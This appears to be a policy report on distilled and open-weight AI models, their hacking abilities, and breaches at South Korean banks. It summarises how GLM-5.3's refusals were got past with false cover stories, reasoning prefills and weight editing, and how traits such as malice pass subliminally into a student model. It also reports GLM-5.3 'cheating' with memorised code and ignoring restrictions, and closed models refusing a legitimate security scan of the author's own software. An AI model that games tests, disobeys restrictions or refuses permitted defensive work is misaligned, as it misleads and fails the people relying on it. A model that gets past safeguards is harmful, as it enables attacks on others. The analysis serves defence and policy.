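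Some traits pass from teacher to student without appearing in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a small GPT model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers alone. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, they used a teacher that earlier training had made malicious. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions.

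The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, so Kimi is unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden traits this way, good or bad. The risk is greater when a company distills one of its models into another built on the same base. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. Screening the text wouldn't help because it contains nothing suspicious, so the developer has to test the finished student.

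In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals. US reference models complied with 8%.

Zhipu's model did better the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with 30 requests for help with clearly malicious hacking, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that called for working exploits but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

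### What it costs to remove refusals and run the model

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, and warned that the results show only the minimum an attacker could get from the model. Anyone with the weights can edit them to remove the refusals.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published in late August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. None of the same attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, telling the model a false cover story worked in 64% of runs, controlling the start of its reasoning worked in 92%, and editing its weights worked in all of them.

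Editing the weights took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. The edited model refused 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Most attackers would pay nothing, because other people put modified versions online within days of the release.

The hardware is a bigger obstacle, though not a large one. Published figures for GLM-5.3's size range from 320 billion to 700 billion parameters. Even at the larger size, the model would fit on a server with eight modern data-center chips at one byte per parameter. At the $2 per chip-hour that Anthropic's figures imply, such a server would cost $16 an hour. The model is too large for a laptop, but a criminal could rent the server with a credit card.

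### How far open models lag behind

Most estimates of the lag compare the release dates of an open model and a closed model with similar scores. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this comparison using 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI separately estimated the lag for models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500.

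| Source | Date | Model and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, combined cyber tests | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Vonk | September 2026 | GLM-5.3, combined cyber tests | about 4 months |
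| Barry | after GLM-5.3's release | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | models for one gaming card, general tests | 6 to 12 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. AISI has fewer network attacks than short tasks, so it considers them weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so it may have slightly underestimated them. All these estimates leave out closed models that labs haven't announced.

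The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded in November that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI's figures support this conclusion, but Barry's don't.

The estimate for gaming cards is more than a year old and doesn't cover hacking. If it held for hacking too, then sometime between October 2026 and April 2027 a home computer could run a model that hacks as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Epoch AI named distillation as one reason small models catch up so quickly. But developers often train small models with popular benchmarks in mind, so these models may take longer to catch up in practical work.

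*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why AI capabilities spread while the leading developers stay ahead. As chips and algorithms improve, it costs less to train a model to a given level of performance, so more developers can do it (the access effect). The same improvements let the developers with the most computing power reach new levels of performance (the performance effect). Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in a few large labs and spread later.

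Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, and that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Efficiency gains alone would let the follower catch up with the leader's present position after

$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

Measured lags are much shorter, so the followers must have larger budgets than this or be learning from the leaders. They could be learning through published research, distillation, or both, and the calculation doesn't show which.

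The leaders' continued progress protects a bank only if somebody uses the stronger models to fix the bank's systems before an attacker arrives.

### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

The House Homeland Security Committee's report gives GLM-5.3 as a leading example of the danger. It cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

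*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. But Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest American model by then, so the near-tie is consistent with a lag of about four months.

Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that GLM-5.3 is capable but less original than its scores indicate. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model did not refuse any of 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, code the model had memorized contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that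 Irregular examined.

Memorization can't explain everything the model did, because in one of Anthropic's sessions it found several previously unknown bugs in a popular browser and chained them into a working attack. This took less than an hour of a researcher's time.

It's unclear how much distillation contributed to GLM-5.3's gains. Zhipu built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu used American models to solve and grade security exercises shortly before the launch. Both accounts could be true, because reinforcement learning needs tasks and grades, and a teacher model can supply both.

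Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the White House's view that distilled models don't match the originals, citing an earlier Zhipu model's hacking skills. If he is right, either distillation transfers more than the White House thinks or Zhipu's own work added a good deal to the model's abilities.

Open release clearly made a difference, because anyone could now use a strong, unmonitored exploit-building model whose refusals were easy to remove. The consequences so far are harder to establish. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert wrote on October 6 that no serious attack had been publicly linked to the model in more than a month. The next day, the security firm CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 as one of the models used against South Korean banks.

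Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but CAISI, which has none, also rated the model's hacking skills highly.

### The breaches at South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, intruders exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more South Korean financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers, KB Kookmin Bank on 119 and Hana Bank on 89 (Lee, 2026, *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

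According to CrowdStrike's account in The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that automates the search for weaknesses and possible routes into a network. DeepSeek's v4.1-flash did most of the AI work, and GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, running through Anthropic's Claude Code software, supplemented it. The House committees call the case an early warning about Chinese open models.

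There is no public evidence that distillation made these attacks possible. DeepSeek has been accused of distilling American models, but nobody has traced the skills used in the attacks to a teacher model or compared v4.1-flash with a version trained without one.

The attack may not have depended on open weights either. CrowdStrike's published findings don't establish whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model on rented servers or bought access from DeepSeek. If the attacker bought access, publishing the weights was irrelevant, and DeepSeek could have closed the account. The attacker also used Grok 4.6, which is a closed model.

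ARTEX probably mattered more than any one model, since the attacker could switch models and keep the tool. But Anthropic reports that attackers can download other tools like ARTEX.

The banks' weaknesses are the best-supported explanation for the breaches. In *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, Park (2026) describes intense scrutiny of the sector's defenses. The compromised systems included a loan inquiry service for outside brokers and a mobile system for employees, which are less obvious targets than a bank's core network. Automation probably let one attacker try more such systems in less time. The case is good evidence that cheap AI helps criminals, but weak evidence that keeping Chinese weights private would have protected the banks.

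### Benefits of open students

Open models are cheap to run, which helps attackers as much as everyone else. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

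A small student costs even less because it can run on a computer its owner already has. A clinic could use one to sort patients' letters without sending them to an AI company. The clinic could fine-tune the model on its own categories, and nobody else could change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. Researchers need open weights for work that requires looking inside a model, including some of AISI's safety research. Most published distillation experiments also use open Qwen or Llama models as students.

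Open models can also help defenders when closed ones refuse, since a safeguard that can't distinguish defenders from attackers hinders both. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* recounts that Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, turned to GLM-5.2 after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, because closed models had failed to help it defend itself. The article also reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to run a security scan of its author's own software.

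Competition is another benefit. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), two Republican chairmen who criticize Chinese models accept that companies have good reasons to choose them, including customization and less reliance on a few proprietary providers. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* accuses those providers of lobbying to hinder open competitors.

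Most of these benefits don't require a dangerous ability. The clinic's letter-sorting model, for example, doesn't need to be able to write exploits. Cyber defense is the difficult exception, because defenders and attackers want the same ability.

### Choices before release

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the data it collects from a teacher model. The best evidence for this approach comes from pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities didn't suffer. This is much better protection than refusals that a team can strip out for $1,200. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

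Filtering a teacher's answers offers limited protection, because the student's base model may already contain the information the filter removes. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out material on making a pathogen more dangerous with little loss to most users, but leaving out material on finding software flaws would also make the model less useful to people who fix them.

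Testers should remove the finished student's refusals, then compare it with its base model and the best open alternative. Irregular's results and CAISI's experience with GLM-5.2 are both good reasons to use unpublished code in these tests. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

Governments can do such tests before a foreign lab publishes its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, when Moonshot planned to release the weights at the end of the month. CAISI reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The two institutes had no power to delay the release.

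A staged release gives selected users access first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu warned about GLM-5.3's hacking skills and held back the weights for two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners examined the model during that time, and Zhipu then published it under the permissive MIT license. The company also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that critics doubt such protections survive a download.

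Two weeks is hardly enough time to repair the software that a model can attack, though it may be enough to find faults in the model's safeguards. Anthropic gave trusted defenders months with Mythos Preview, and the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Tying the release date to progress on such repairs would make more sense than setting a fixed number of days.

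Waiting also has drawbacks. Zhipu argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and a long delay leaves them without one. The delay also achieves less if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime. Still, uncertain test results are a reason to delay publication, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

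### Choices after release

Hosting sites can list a model's known teachers, require users to identify themselves, and remove copies modified to eliminate refusals. These measures make misuse less convenient, but they won't stop anyone who already has the files, and the MIT license lets those people share them elsewhere.

Procurement rules protect the buyer more than the public. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code after being explicitly told not to. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises checking how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access. A hospital could require such a test and a record of the model's origins before connecting a model to patient files. The two House chairmen favor safeguards tailored to sensitive uses, which is more sensible than applying the same rule to hospitals and food-delivery apps.

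Wider defenses work against every model, whether open, closed, distilled or original. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for them in June 2026. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

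If open models trail by four to seven months, defenders have about that long to prepare for whatever the best closed models can do today. An organization that takes a year to replace a vulnerable system will be too late.

South Korea's banks are now hiring specialists and using AI to attack their own systems. They started after customers had begun to leave. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion to 655.4 trillion won.

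Better American open models could reduce dependence on Chinese developers and come with a documented history. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes the rapid spread of Chinese models to low prices and published weights, so an American alternative would have to compete on both. An American model with GLM-5.3's abilities would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers could remove its refusals just as cheaply. American labs could instead distill their own models into small open ones that are good at ordinary work, and leave out the training that makes a model good at building exploits.
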